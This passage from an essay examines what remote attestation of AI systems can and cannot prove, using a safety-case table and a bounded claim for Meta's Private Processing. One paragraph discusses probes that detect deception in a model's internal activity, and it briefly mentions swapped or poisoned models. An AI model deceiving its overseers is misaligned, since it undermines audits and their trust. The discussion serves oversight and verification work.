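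Two other proposals call for evidence about the AI itself. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that governance requires "capability attestation" as well as proof that an agent runs on verified hardware. *Position* (2026) argues that many governance rules assume verification methods that only partly exist, and that people routinely treat the substitutes as more conclusive than they are. It suggests that by 2028, developers could send EU regulators a certificate from a 72-hour audit inside a TEE. The certificate would contain the TEE's hash and two results from examining the model's internal activity.

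One result would be the score of a probe, a simple classifier used to detect something such as deception from the model's internal activity. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The other result would be how much the model's behavior changes when auditors switch off that activity. The attestation would show a regulator that the auditors got these numbers from that model. But a probe score of 0.95 doesn't show how often the model deceives people, so the regulator would need other tests for that.

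### Why safety arguments still need proof of identity

People who promote attestation reasonably reply that any safety argument about a remote system relies on evidence about a particular model or program, so it has to show that the remote system is running the same one. Aguirre and Millet give the example of an auditor who correctly certifies a model, after which the provider deploys a different one. Users then get no benefit from the audit, and they can't tell.

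Today this step often rests on very weak evidence. In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a health technology regulator describes receiving test reports as PDFs, many of them made from screenshots. A regulator can't tell from a screenshot which version of the software produced the result. Even a company that holds the weights and controls the servers can lack proof that an approved model ran unmodified, as OPAQUE points out in Poireault's article.

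Knowing which software is running matters even in designs that don't rely on the model behaving well. Suppose a customer service model can only choose from 50 replies that a lawyer has approved. A swapped or poisoned model could choose the wrong reply but couldn't invent a new one, so customers have less need to know which model is running, but they still need to know that the program enforcing the restriction is the one somebody reviewed.

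Attestation also makes audits cheaper, because one thorough audit can serve every customer whose server reports the same hash. The Trusted Computing Group considers this sharing essential, since nobody can audit every piece of software separately.

### Attestation in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. They break the main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each, so reviewers can challenge each claim separately.

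Suppose Meta wanted to argue that WhatsApp's summaries of unread messages are safe enough for chats between friends, and defined this as leaving out something important in at most 1% of summaries. Its safety case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What a pass contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The phone is connected to a server that loaded logged software | AMD's signed report, with the phone's nonce and the connection's key | Nearly everything, if the private key stays secret |
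| The log covers everything that affects the summaries | Reviews of the code, and tests with malicious inputs | Hashes of what the servers measured, but no evidence that nothing is missing |
| Nobody has changed the system since it loaded | Proofs about the code, frequent restarts, counts of memory errors | Only the starting point |
| The logged model and prompt leave out something important in at most 1% of summaries | Tests on realistic conversations, published with the hashes | A way to confirm that the tests used the same model and prompt |
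| A rate of 1% is acceptable for these chats | A decision by users, Meta or a regulator | Nothing |

Laying out the argument this way makes overstatement easier to spot. A company that offers only an attestation has nothing to put in the last row and very little to put in the two above it.

Attestation also shows when a safety case has gone out of date. If Meta logs a new model, the test results in the fourth row no longer apply until somebody repeats the tests. Outsiders can see the new hash and ask for new results. Meta could go further and have phones reject any model without them:

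`accept model hash h only if h is in the log`
`AND a named evaluator has published test results for h`

This would delay every release by the time it takes to run the tests. The delay may be worthwhile for a new model, but it could expose users to a known danger when the server program needs an urgent security fix, so Meta would probably want to apply the rule only to models and prompts.

### A bounded claim for Private Processing

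Meta could replace a general assurance that Private Processing is secure with a statement that people can check. The following one uses what Meta and its auditors had published by October 2026, with an invented time of connection:

| | |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 2:05 p.m. on December 3, 2026, this phone connected to a server that had loaded software registered in a public log. |
| What the servers measured | AMD's chip measured the firmware, kernel, start-up settings and initial RAM disk. That software checked the rest of the operating system and the service containers. It also has to check the machine that runs the model, which in turn has to check the model and system prompt against the log. The phone does not repeat those last checks. |
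| When | The chip took its measurements when the server started. It signed a report for this connection that covers a random number the phone had just chosen. The list of withdrawn software was less than 24 hours old. |
| Who examined it | Trail of Bits and NCC Group, which Meta paid, reviewed an earlier version in 2025. Eligible researchers can inspect the logged programs. Only reviewers under contract to Meta can see the models and prompts. |
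| What is not covered | Whether the answers are accurate or harmless. Instructions hidden in messages or web pages. Changes that an attacker makes after startup. Physical attacks on the chips. Theft of the connection's private key. Mistakes in the WhatsApp app, which performs the check. |

"Had loaded" is accurate, whereas "is running" would depend on the third premise. "Registered" is better than "approved" or "verified" because Cloudflare records the hashes without judging the software. The date of the audits is included because Meta has since changed parts of the design, including how the server handles its keys.

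Few people would read all this on a phone. A shorter version could say, "This server loaded software that Meta has publicly registered. We have not checked whether the summary is correct." A nurse reading summaries of patients' messages would need the second sentence most, though a marketing department would want to remove it.

Meta could strengthen the statement by adding test results. Suppose an independent evaluator ran the logged model and prompt on 1,000 realistic conversations and found that 10 summaries left out something important. Meta could then add the evaluator's name, the two hashes and the result, with its 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. That interval extends above the 1% limit in the safety case, so Meta would need a larger test before claiming to meet the limit.
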